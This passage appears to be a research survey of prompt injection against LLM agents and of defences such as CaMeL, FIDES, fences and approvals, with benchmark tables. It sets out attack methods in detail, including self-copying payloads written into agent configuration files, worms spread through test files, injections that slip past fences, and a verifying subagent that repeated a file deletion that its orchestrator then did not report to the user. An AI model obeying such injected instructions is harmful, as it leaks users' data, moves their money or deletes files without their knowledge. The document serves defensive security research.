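By the last step, the courier's instruction has moved from a tool return to the sender's user turn, which developers train models to obey. A monitor on the reader's tool calls would flag nothing, because the reader only opened the mailbox. A filter on text from outside the system could catch the instruction only in the first step. The notification agent that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested failed in this way.

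Agents can also influence one another without sending a direct message. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how a payload in a shared chat history spreads as each agent reads the history and refers back to it. In *When Child Inherits* (2026), an agent starts subagents that inherit its memory, including anything an attacker has put there.

Having a second agent verify the first one's work does not help if both read the same injected instruction. In a test run from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user asked for Python advice from a web page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. One subagent deleted the file and returned the advice. The orchestrator then asked another subagent to verify the answer. That subagent fetched the page, confirmed its title, headings and topics, and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator accepted both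 answers and did not tell the user the file was missing.

### Whether models trust other agents more than users or documents

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) used three entry points to try to make 18 models install malware. They counted a model as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts worked.

| Entry point | Vulnerable models |
|---|---|
| User turn | 17 of 18 |
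| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent's request | 18 of 18 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 refused to run a command when they found it in a document but ran the same command when another agent asked. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

But the experiment changed more than the sender. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions, and it saw the command without the suspicious document around it. A model might obey a human just as readily under those conditions.

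Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) found that most models sent more money to humans than to other agents in money-sending games. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested a system of six agents that analyse financial documents. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time through tool outputs, 31% through messages between agents and 19% through the user's input. None of these studies used current models, and none kept the task, the wording and the role fixed while changing only the sender, so they don't establish that models generally trust other agents more. They do show that many models will obey a malicious request from an agent whose orders they normally follow.

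### Payloads that copy themselves

A payload that can make one agent write to another can also include instructions to pass the payload on, as in Greshake and colleagues' email attack. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tests a similar email that contains a phishing link and instructions to copy itself, so the agent unknowingly forwards both when it sends an email.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, built a version that survives restarts, and tested it on OpenClaw agents that share chat channels:

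1. An infected agent recommends some setup steps to another agent. It shares a web page, suggests a skill or sends the text itself.
2. The victim adds the steps to a configuration file, which OpenClaw loads into the system prompt at the start of every session.
3. When the victim next starts, it carries out the attacker's command.
4. A rule in the same file tells the victim to send the payload to others whenever it replies in a shared channel.

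In 2,250 trials with five models from around the start of 2026, the complete cycle worked 63% of the time, ranging from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. Skills were the most effective route at 82%, compared with 55% for text in a message and 51% for a web page. An infected agent could try up to three times, which raised the rate for DeepSeek V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

The payload lasted longer in chains of agents when it was passed on as a file than as message text. Out of a maximum of five steps, it spread for an average of 4.8 in skill files. In message text it spread for only 3.0, because each model reworded the text and weakened it. In 90 trials with five restarts each, no infected agent removed the payload on its own.

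Kimi K2.5 often blocked the attacker's command but still passed the payload on. It executed the command in 48% of trials and infected other agents in 55%. A monitor that looks only for dangerous commands would miss agents that pass on the payload without executing the command. The monitor would also have to check outgoing messages and changes to the configuration file.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how far the payload would spread if every agent met five others in each round. Even if people cleaned half of the infected agents per round, between 37% and 58% would stay infected, depending on the model. This estimate assumes that all agents run the same model and mix evenly, which isn't true of real networks. OpenClaw's sandbox, which restricts what the agent can change on its computer, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public deployments the researchers examined had the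 controls that would break the cycle of infection switched on.

Fu and colleagues found that a payload can spread between agents that never communicate. Their attack made a coding agent write a new test interface containing the payload. A fresh agent ran the test, followed the payload's instruction and wrote another such interface. With each of three models, the payload completed all five steps the researchers tried. A check on messages between agents would not have detected it, because the agents shared only the test files.

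### Defences tested between agents

Paul and Nandy tested four defences, alone and together. They used 14 types of attack with 50 payloads each and reported the highest attack success rate among three models from 2024. The last column covers attacks that make the orchestrator misdirect work or keep a compromised task running.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
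|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of contributors | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| A filter on everything entering or leaving an agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

It is hard to explain why attacks through messages between agents succeeded as often as before, even though the filter examined every message. Paul and Nandy credit signatures with most of the protection against these attacks, since an attacker cannot forge them. But the reader in the mailbox example would sign its report with its own valid key, so a signature would not stop it from passing on the courier's instruction. The record of contributors could help if the receiving agent treats everything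 that came from outside as untrusted. The researchers also did not adapt their attacks to the defences.

Filtering every message causes false alarms to add up over a task. The filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages, and a task in this system involves about 15 messages. If the errors were independent, about 29% of harmless tasks would have at least one false alarm.

Limiting tools by role stopped agents from using other tools, but it did not reduce attacks through messages. In the mailbox example, the sender's role includes sending email, so its permissions would allow it to forward the payslip. Multi-CaMeL handles this case more directly by blocking any instruction that depends on a tool return.

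A monitor in front of the sender's tool could also block the payslip if it compares the call with the user's original request. If it has access only to the supervisor's instructions, the call will look authorised.

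## How early a restriction must take effect

A monitor can change what it allows partway through a task. For example, it can remove the mailbox assistant's sending tool once the assistant has read outside text. This fails if the model can act on the attacker's text before the restriction takes effect.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Dongol works out how early a restriction must take effect. The paper presents PlanTERS, a mathematical framework for plan-then-execute agents, which fix their steps before they read anything untrusted. Dongol used it to prove which of 25 small agents leak the user's data, writing the proofs with help from Claude Code and verifying them in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In the framework, the attacker decides which text the model obeys and when, so the results don't depend on how well a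 particular model resists a particular payload.

### Why forbidding all influence is too strict

Noninterference, the classical requirement for keeping data secret, means that an observer sees the same thing in any two runs that differ only in the secret data. For an agent, the secrets are the user's data, and the observer is an attacker who can send the agent emails and receive its messages.

Suppose a user authorises an assistant to send their availability to anyone who asks for a meeting, and an attacker sends an ordinary request. The reply offers Thursday if the user is free then, and another day otherwise. The attacker's email is the same in both cases but the reply depends on the calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference, even though it does what the user wanted and the email contains no injection.

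Developers can write exceptions that name what an agent may release. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a programming language for agents with a noninterference guarantee checked in the proof assistant Lean. Programs can relax the guarantee for confidentiality without weakening it for integrity, or the reverse. Dongol objects that somebody has to write a release policy for each task, and that these policies describe what the agent may release, not what an injection adds.

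Counting every injection the model obeys as a failure would also be too strict. If the attacker writes "send me your availability" and the model obeys, the attacker learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed.

### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

PlanTERS compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks.

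To make this exact, let $S(r)$ be the secrets in a run $r$, $A(r)$ the text the attacker supplies and $O(r)$ what the attacker observes. Two runs form a leak if

$$A(r_1) = A(r_2) \quad\text{and}\quad O(r_1) \neq O(r_2).$$

The attacker supplied the same text both times and saw different results, so the results reveal something about the secrets. For every leak of the real agent, relative security requires two runs of the reference agent, with secrets $S(r_1)$ and $S(r_2)$, that also form a leak. The attacker's email in the reference runs can differ from the one in the real runs.

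Four of Dongol's agents show how this works:

- **Leaky Summariser** reads the user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which its plan never uses. The attacker's email contains an instruction to fetch a page with the account number in its address. The model makes this call after reading the email, and the plan then continues with the summary. Different account numbers produce different addresses, but the reference agent never fetches anything, so the real agent is insecure.
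- **Fenced Summariser** is the same agent with a fence, meaning that the monitor removes the fetching tool in the same step that delivers the email. The model still tries to fetch the page, but the monitor refuses and the attacker sees nothing. The agent is secure.
- **Meeting Reply** sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection makes it send the calendar without a request. The reference agent would send the same calendar in answer to a genuine request, so the real agent is secure.
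- **Reset Code** does the same job but also has access to a private reset code, which an injection makes it send. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so the real agent is insecure.

The verdict on Meeting Reply covers only the injection described, whereas Dongol proves a general result for fences.

The definition can also be too lenient. Suppose a plan compares the attacker's guess with a secret code and replies only "right" or "wrong". An attacker can tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them. An injection that makes the agent send the whole code therefore counts as secure, even though each "right" or "wrong" reply reveals very little. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rules out this example, because the emails in its reference runs can depend on the attacker's original emails but not on the secrets.

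### Late, middle and early fences

Relative security comes from research on processors. To save time, a modern processor runs some instructions before it knows whether the program needs them, and an attack called Spectre can extract secrets from the traces this leaves. *Relative Security* (Derrick, Dongol and colleagues, 2025) compares programs on such a processor with the same programs run without this shortcut. A programmer can insert a fence instruction that makes the processor wait. Derrick and colleagues recommend placing it as late as possible, so the processor can still do most of its early work.

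A fence just before the leaking instruction can be enough to stop a Spectre leak, since the vulnerable program already contains that instruction. This advice doesn't carry over to agents, because an injection adds its own leaking call, and the model can make that call at any step after it reads the attacker's text.

Dongol demonstrates this with three agents whose plans call a lock. Once a plan has called the lock, the monitor blocks every attempt to send anything for the rest of the run.

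| Agent | Order of steps | When an injected message can go out | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Read the email, read a secret, lock | Between reading the secret and locking | The secret |
| Middle Fence | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Between reading the email and locking | Private data already in memory |
| Early Fence | Lock, then read the email | Never | Nothing |

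Middle Fence can still leak private data. The agent can no longer send anything by the time it reads the secret, but its memory may already contain private data from an earlier session, and the model needs only one step between the email and the lock to send it. With Early Fence, the model can still follow the email's instructions at any later step, but the monitor will block the call.

A lock must be called before the email arrives because the call is a separate step in the plan. The monitor in Fenced Summariser can act when the email arrives because it delivers the email and removes the tool in one step.

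### The fence theorem

The fence theorem generalises this result. Let $I$ be the tools that an injection can make the model call, $R$ the tools that the monitor removes at the first untrusted read, and $G$ the tools that a later trusted input, such as a message from the user, can restore. The agent is relatively secure if

$$I \subseteq R \quad\text{and}\quad R \cap G = \varnothing.$$

So the monitor must remove every tool an injection could use and never give it back. The theorem holds for every plan that eventually finishes, under three further conditions:

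- **Each injection is a single tool call.** The call can include any of the agent's secrets, but the agent doesn't store the result.
- **The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.** The attacker can choose any schedule, but the model can't decide whether to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's last answer.
- **The attacker sees only messages.** This means their contents and order, but not their timing or any calls the monitor refused.

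The monitor removes the tool before the model makes an injected call, so the monitor refuses the call and nothing else changes. The reference agent waits during that step and does the same thing as the real agent at every other step. Each run of the real agent therefore looks to the attacker exactly like a run of the reference agent with the same emails and secrets, which also satisfies the stricter version of relative security.

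Injections that do more than make one call can get around a fence. In another of Dongol's examples, the agent's plan is to read a secret and an email, then send the email back to its author. The injection makes the model run a short program that replaces the stored email with the secret. The program calls no tool, so the monitor has no call to refuse, and the agent sends the secret to the email's author when it carries out the rest of the plan. A fence is enough against such programs only if the agent discards their changes to its memory and the fence stops them from reading further untrusted sources.

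### Giving tools back

An assistant that handles one email after another needs its tools back for each new task. If the monitor restores them while an old email is still in the model's context, the model can follow instructions in that email and leak the next secret it reads. Starting a new model session first is safer because it clears the context. Dongol proves that the monitor can then restore the tools, provided the model eventually continues with the plan rather than following injected instructions forever.

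A new session helps only if no untrusted text carries over from the old one. Dongol models SpAIware, a 2024 attack in which a web page or document made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, ChatGPT showed images whose web addresses contained the user's messages, so loading the images sent the messages to the attacker. If a monitor restores the image tool for each session and leaves it available when the saved memory loads, the agent leaks the messages. The monitor prevents this if it treats the memory as untrusted text and removes the tool again when the memory loads.

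A restriction must take effect even earlier against malicious tool descriptions, because the agent reads them before anything else. Removing only the tools of the supplier who wrote the description isn't enough, because an injection can also make the agent misuse another supplier's email tool.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

With approvals, an agent can still use its tools after it has read untrusted text. In Dongol's example, the agent reads an email, the user approves a reply and the plan sends it. Suppose the approval allows the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains:

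1. The agent reads an email with an instruction to send the user's private data to the attacker.
2. The user approves a harmless reply.
3. Before the plan sends the reply, the model obeys the email and sends the private data. The monitor allows this because the user has approved one message.
4. The plan tries to send the reply, but the injected call has used up the approval, so the monitor refuses.

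If the user approves the exact reply instead, the monitor refuses the call in step 3 unless the private data matches the reply exactly. If they match, the injected call sends the approved text and the monitor refuses the plan's own call to send it. Either way, the attacker receives one message with the approved text, so approving exact calls is secure against an attacker who sees only messages, again provided the model doesn't obey injections forever.

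An attacker who can also measure timing would learn whether the private data matches the reply, because the reply comes one step early when the two texts are identical.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists ChatGPT Actions and LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, among the products that tie approval to the tool instead of the literal command. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) discusses 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products have since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in the other five, it stayed valid after the facts it depended on had changed. Even approval of an exact call can therefore be out of date by the time the agent acts, so Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the approval again when the action takes effect.

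### Verdicts on other defences

Dongol also judged small models of several other defences. A budget in this table limits how many messages the agent can send.

| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of one message, still unused when the agent reads the email | Leaks | The injection can use the budget before the plan does |
| Budget of one message, used before the agent reads the email | Secure against injected messages | The agent has no messages left to send |
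| Spotlighting | Leaks | The model may obey marked text |
| Dual LLM without labels | Leaks | The quarantined model can copy private notes into the planned reply |
| Dual LLM with CaMeL-style labels | Secure | The monitor refuses any message derived from the notes |
| The same labels, with a plan that branches on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks | The choice of branch can reveal something about the notes |

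Spotlighting fails in PlanTERS's analysis because the paper assumes the worst possible model. Any marking that keeps different texts distinct leaves an injected instruction recoverable, so some model could recognise and obey it. This proves that spotlighting offers no guarantee, but tests are needed to measure how often it stops attacks on a real model.

The labelled dual-LLM agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves, as long as the attacker can't see the contents of refused messages. But it can't send even an honest reply. The quarantined model has the private notes when it writes the reply, so the agent labels every reply as private.

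The branching example leaks in the same way as the lender's "yes" in FIDES. The plan sends the attacker a public 1 or 0, and a hijacked quarantined model can make that value depend on the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values by the conditions that led to them, but Dongol did not model it.

Some verdicts depend on a narrow definition of what the attacker sees. Suppose the monitor lets the agent fetch only one newsletter's address. An injection could make the agent request the newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden address otherwise. Anyone who saw whether the newsletter was fetched would learn whether the secret was 0. PlanTERS misses this leak in its message-only setting, which compares only runs with the same number of messages between reads. It detects the leak when the attacker can also see timing.

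### What the proofs leave out

PlanTERS doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. This excludes the ordinary agent loop, including the basic version of the mailbox assistant. PlanTERS also excludes multi-agent systems and tools whose reply depends on the query. For example, an attacker who runs a search engine could receive private data in a query and choose the answer based on that data.

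Relative security also does not cover hijacking that leaks nothing, such as an injected payment of a fixed sum. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), a follow-up paper from later in November, adds a test called relative integrity. It requires that if the attacker can influence what the agent does, the reference agent can do the same things, given the same trusted inputs and some untrusted text.

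Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice. If an instruction in the invoice makes the agent also send £1,000 to an attacker, the agent fails the test, because the reference agent never makes a second payment. If the instruction only changes the payee to the attacker, the agent passes, because the reference agent would also pay the attacker if the invoice named them as the payee. The test therefore doesn't catch false addresses or account numbers.

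The fence theorem extends to relative integrity, but some other defences pass only the test for leaks. For example, an agent limited to one web address can still fetch that address even if the user never asked it to.

An agent can also pass both tests when it shouldn't. In an online game, players protected accounts by telling a model to grant access only to people who gave the right code. The input "[correct password]" opened 43 accounts that used 36 different codes. In a replay of the game, Dongol put a private record behind each account. The agent passed both tests because someone with the right code could have opened any one account legitimately. A stricter test, relative robustness, requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. The agent fails this test because no single honest input opens all the accounts. Having ordinary software check the entered code,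 rather than the model, fixes the problem.

None of these tests measures whether the agent finishes its work. A monitor that refuses every call passes them all, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't do anything either. A fence can also block some of the agent's work. In Dongol's model of an AgentDojo banking task, removing the payment tool before the agent reads a bill stops the injected payment but also stops the agent from paying the bill. A list of permitted payees lets the agent pay the bill and blocks transfers to unknown accounts, but an injection can still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

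## What isolation costs and what it leaves open

Supporters of isolation accept a less flexible agent in return for a guarantee. Critics reply that useful work often depends on what the agent reads during the task. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that defences with a fixed plan look practical mainly because the usual tests rarely require the agent to change its plan.

### How many tasks isolated agents complete

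Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL, which commits to a program before any tool returns data, on 57 tasks from AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel suites. They also tested two less rigid systems. DRIFT plans a sequence of calls but lets a model approve departures from it, and Progent checks calls against rules it can revise. The table shows utility without an attack.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | DRIFT | Progent |
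|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 49.1% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 50.9% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 66.7% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 59.6% | 78.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 45.6% | 63.2% |

CaMeL reduced performance by 25 to 51 percentage points, but neither fixed nor adaptive attacks succeeded against it in more than 1.8% of cases on any model.

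*APEX* reports a much smaller loss with the same DeepSeek model. On all 97 AgentDojo tasks, the agent completed 86 without a defence and 74 with CaMeL. Ma and colleagues left out the 40 Workspace tasks, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Of the other 57 tasks, CaMeL completed 22 in their test and at least 34 in the *APEX* test, since no more than 40 of the 74 it completed there could be Workspace tasks. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the two teams set CaMeL up. Under attack in the *APEX* test, the agent completed slightly more user tasks with CaMeL (74.9%) than without a defence (73.8%).

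FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop but stores untrusted data in variables. Costa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. When the four suites are weighted by number of tasks, an ordinary agent completed about 82% of tasks, and 41% once label policies checked its calls. An agent with FIDES's variables completed 61% with the policy checks switched off, so hiding the data alone lowered completion by about 21 points. The loss from policy checks depended on the type of task. For the ordinary agent, they cut completion in Slack from 93.3% to 20.0% but did not reduce it in Travel, where many tasks only require looking things up.

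Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL with all data policies off, so their results reflect only the effect of its fixed plans and separate models. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test about industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced utility by an average of 21.6 points across five models. The two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points. This suggests that better planners lose less, but in Ma and colleagues' results, DeepSeek completed the most tasks without a defence and lost the most with CaMeL.

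Isolation also takes more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended GPT-4o agent on the median AgentDojo task. A filter in the same comparison used 2.67 times as many output tokens but only about half the input, so isolation's extra computation relative to the filter came mainly from input tokens.

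### Why some tasks cannot be planned in advance

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the planner can choose every tool call from the request alone. Sending a user the summary of three emails is an example, because the calls are the same whatever the emails contain. In a data-dependent task, the choice of calls depends on what the tools return. For example, a user may ask the agent to create a calendar event only if one of the emails requests a meeting. In FIDES, the quarantined model can give the planner a yes-or-no answer about whether there is a request, then extract the date, time and participants into a variable for the calendar call. An attacker who controls $k$ such answers can choose among at most $2^k$ sequences of calls, all of which the planner would already make for some set of answers.

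This works because the planner can specify the right question in advance. In one AgentDyn scenario, the bank responds to a large payment by asking the user to verify their account with a code it just emailed. In another, a code repository rejects an update and returns an instruction to download the latest version first. A program written before the first call can include a branch for each of these responses, but only if the planner predicts them.

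A fixed plan can also continue when it should stop. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe cases where one agent asked another for data about a particular machine or period and received data for a similar one. The first agent's program had no step to check that the data matched the request, so it used the wrong data.

### Tasks that change while the agent works

AgentDyn has 60 user tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. In every task, the agent has to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a request to log in first. By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need a change of plan. AgentDyn's tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 for AgentDojo's. Pairing AgentDyn's tasks with 28 attacker goals gives 560 attack cases.

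The table shows results for GPT-4o under AgentDojo's fixed "important message" attack. Tool Filter has a model choose the tools for a task at the start.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
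| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so its perfect security result has little practical value here. Progent's mistakes in setting permissions built up over long tasks until it blocked almost every useful tool. Among the filters, PIGuard misclassified helpful instructions as attacks. When Prompt Guard 2 flagged something, it discarded the whole tool return, including data the agent needed. The 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign completed 55.0% of tasks, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded against it.

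Li and colleagues, some of whom also built DRIFT and PIGuard, chose only tasks that require a change of plan. CaMeL's score of zero therefore shows that it can't do such tasks, but not how common they are. Neither AgentDyn nor AgentDojo draws its tasks from a sample of what people actually ask agents to do.

The need for a new plan also can't explain all of CaMeL's losses on AgentDojo. In the *APEX* test, CaMeL completed 12 fewer tasks than the undefended agent, but Li and colleagues count only six tasks that need a change of plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues still traced most of the failures in their tests to plans made before the agent saw any data. One possible explanation is that a program has to anticipate the format of the data as well as the order of the calls.

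### Correct plans with false data

Even when a plan is safe, an attacker can supply false values for a step the user wanted. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a user asked a banking agent to pay the December bill in a certain file. In the fixed attack, the file contained an instruction to pay the attacker, written as if it came from the user. PIGuard removed the instruction. In the adaptive attack, the file contained an ordinary-looking bill for a fee of 0.01, with the attacker's account as the payee and a notice that the payment details had changed. PIGuard let it through, and the agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, paid the attacker and reported that the bill was settled.

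A planner that had never seen the bill would have made the same calls, one to read the file and one to send money. A label policy strict enough to block this payment would also block payments on genuine bills, just as it would block Bob's real address in the meeting notes. In Ma and colleagues' Banking tests, CaMeL stopped every attack on all five models but reduced DeepSeek's utility from 93.8% to 37.5%.

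False content can do harm even when the message goes to the right recipient. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the planner then sends as intended. A policy that accepted only trusted text would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from sending a summary of any outside email.

*APEX* reports a weaker result for CaMeL on part of Agent Security Bench, a benchmark that puts attackers' tools alongside the legitimate ones. Attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time with CaMeL and 59.8% without a defence. On a subset of these cases, optimising the injected text raised the attack success rate against CaMeL from 10.8% to 26.3%. This is surprising because CaMeL's planner never reads tool returns, so it may partly reflect how the researchers adapted CaMeL to the benchmark.

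### Requests that leave the action open

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user's requests by how much they leave to outside content:

- **Fully specified:** the request gives the action and its details, such as changing the user's address to a stated one.
- **Details open:** the request gives the action, but the agent has to find a detail such as the payee.
- **Action open:** the request leaves the action itself to outside content, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list" at a web address.

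They attacked agents with AutoDojo, an automated search that sees only how often a payload works. A model reads a ranked list of earlier payloads, suggests why each succeeded or failed and writes a new one. The search repeats this six times. Each payload $x$ gets the score

$$S(x) = \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}[\text{the attack succeeds in case } c \text{ with payload } x],$$

where $C$ contains all the user requests that lead the agent to the same document. The attacker therefore has to write one payload that works for many requests. The table shows attack success rates on GPT-4o-mini.

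| Defence | Action open | Details open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| PIGuard | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| ProtectAI detector | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Progent | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT | 4.2% | 8.0% | 3.9% |
| ROPE (origin check) | 8.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The filters did worst when the request didn't specify the action, because a payload could look like one more item on the list. The evidence is thin, since this category has only 24 attack cases from four user tasks. On AgentDyn, which has 12 such tasks, Ma and colleagues found the same general pattern in the shopping and GitHub settings but not in the daily life setting.

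Progent and DRIFT have low rates, but for many open requests they permit only tools that read data. This restriction blocks the attacker's action, and it also blocks any item on the list that would change something, even though the user asked for it.

In one AgentDyn scenario, the user says that John has emailed about updating a code repository and asks the agent to follow John's instructions. Anyone who can write in that email then has the user's authority. Checking the sender would exclude a stranger who pretends to be John, but not someone who has taken over his account. *APEX* acknowledges that its rules can't fully express such requests in advance. It suggests limiting who may give instructions and which actions they may authorise, and having the user approve any change to those limits.

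### Attacks close to the user's own task

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested attacks whose goal resembles the correct result. Their October benchmark, NTBench, starts from a correct answer or tool call $y_{\text{ref}}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of incorrect or harmful results, the near targets are

$$\{\,y \in \mathcal{D} : d(y, y_{\text{ref}}) \le \epsilon\,\},$$

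where $d$ measures how different two results are and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. In practice, the researchers didn't calculate this distance. They asked a model to keep most of the correct result, introduce an error or some harm, and write an instruction that would produce the change.

One AgentDojo user wants a recurring payment to a given account for the amount they usually pay for Spotify. The correct call schedules a payment of 50.0 for 1 April. An ordinary attack tries to change the user's password, while the near-target attacks try to move the payment to 2 April or raise it to 51.0.

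Each model faced three fixed instructions per sample, and an attack counted as successful if any of them worked. The table shows success rates on AgentDojo, with no defence outside the model.

| Model | Ordinary target | Incorrect near target | Harmful near target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
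| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |

On AgentDyn, incorrect near targets succeeded in 16.5% to 43.4% of samples, while ordinary targets succeeded in at most 6.3%. Training against injections didn't close the gap. In question answering, summarisation and similar tasks, attacks on Meta-SecAlign, which was trained this way, succeeded 3.2% of the time with ordinary targets and 36.7% with incorrect near ones.

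Human reviewers checked a sample of the agents' incorrect targets and confirmed that 98% were real errors. The comparison has a weakness, because a near-target attack that used a tool counted as a success once the agent made the matching call, while an ordinary attack had to change the simulated data. Many of the errors, such as a payment made one day late, would gain an attacker little. Gong and colleagues don't claim that near targets help an attacker who has a particular goal.

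Isolation systems were not tested on these examples, but the examples suggest where isolation would help. In an AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to star a repository, and the attacker wants the agent to delete it first. A fixed plan contains no deletion, so that attack should fail. The Spotify payment is harder to protect, because the plan already includes the payment and the attacker only has to change the amount. If the quarantined model reads the transaction history to find the usual amount, it also reads the attacker's text in a payment's subject line and may return 51.0 instead. Ordinary code that took the amount from the number field of the correct transaction would avoid this.

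### Asking the user to confirm

A common response to these problems is to let the user decide when the agent meets something unexpected. In AgentDyn, agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, for example when a website required a code, so Li and colleagues told them to finish without asking. Their results therefore don't measure what an available user could have contributed.

Tallam and Miller believe that many of CaMeL's failures come from treating all untrusted data as equally risky, and that asking only about riskier actions would recover some of the lost utility. They support this with results from access control in cloud systems, not with tests on agents. Their remedy also can't recover the 21.6 points that CaMeL lost on AssetOpsBench, where no policy refused anything.

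Asking the user can itself create a risk. Ma and colleagues cite *ASPI* (2026), which found that agents became much more vulnerable to injection while seeking clarification of an ambiguous request. Near-target attacks are also hard for a person to catch, because a user asked to approve a payment of 51.0 may not remember that the usual amount is 50.0.

### Narrower agents for risky work

An agent with fewer tools gives an attacker fewer options. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, Tool Filter cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. But the model that selects the tools has to predict which ones the task will need. In the *APEX* test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Tool Filter reduced utility on AgentDojo from 88.7% to 21.6%. On AgentDyn, it often removed tools that seemed irrelevant at the start but turned out to be essential.

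These results concern an agent that limits what it can do for each request. A developer could instead build a separate agent for one risky job, such as paying bills from registered suppliers, and choose its tools and permitted payees by hand. That avoids having to guess the right limits at the start of each task, but none of these experiments measured how much work such an agent could do.

### Replanning under restrictions

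The evidence is better for letting the agent change its plan while code limits what it may do. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues found that ROPE, which checks where important arguments came from, reduced utility only from 46.7% to 43.3%, and AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, utility fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%, and 0.7% of attacks succeeded. Some of Ma's group also designed ROPE, so an outside test would be useful.

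*APEX* keeps its contract of permitted actions fixed but lets the agent choose the order of the steps. When it refuses a call, it first tries to rebuild the call from values it has already verified. If that isn't possible, it removes the suspect data and gives the rest to a fresh agent. It stops the task if the same conflict occurs again.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, *APEX* completed 86.6% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, about two percentage points below the undefended agent, and no attacks succeeded. Removing its recovery steps lowered utility under attack from 85.1% to 62.2% on the Agent Security Bench cases while attack success stayed at zero, so the steps restored useful work there without weakening the protection. On a test of malicious tool descriptions, removing them lowered utility under attack from 75.5% to 48.2% and raised attack success from zero to 1.1%.

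*APEX* has no results on AgentDyn, which would be a harder test of its fixed permissions. If a bank asks for a code during a payment, the agent could read the email containing the code, because reading changes nothing. But the user never mentioned submitting a code to verify the account, so *APEX* would refuse that action unless the permissions already covered it.
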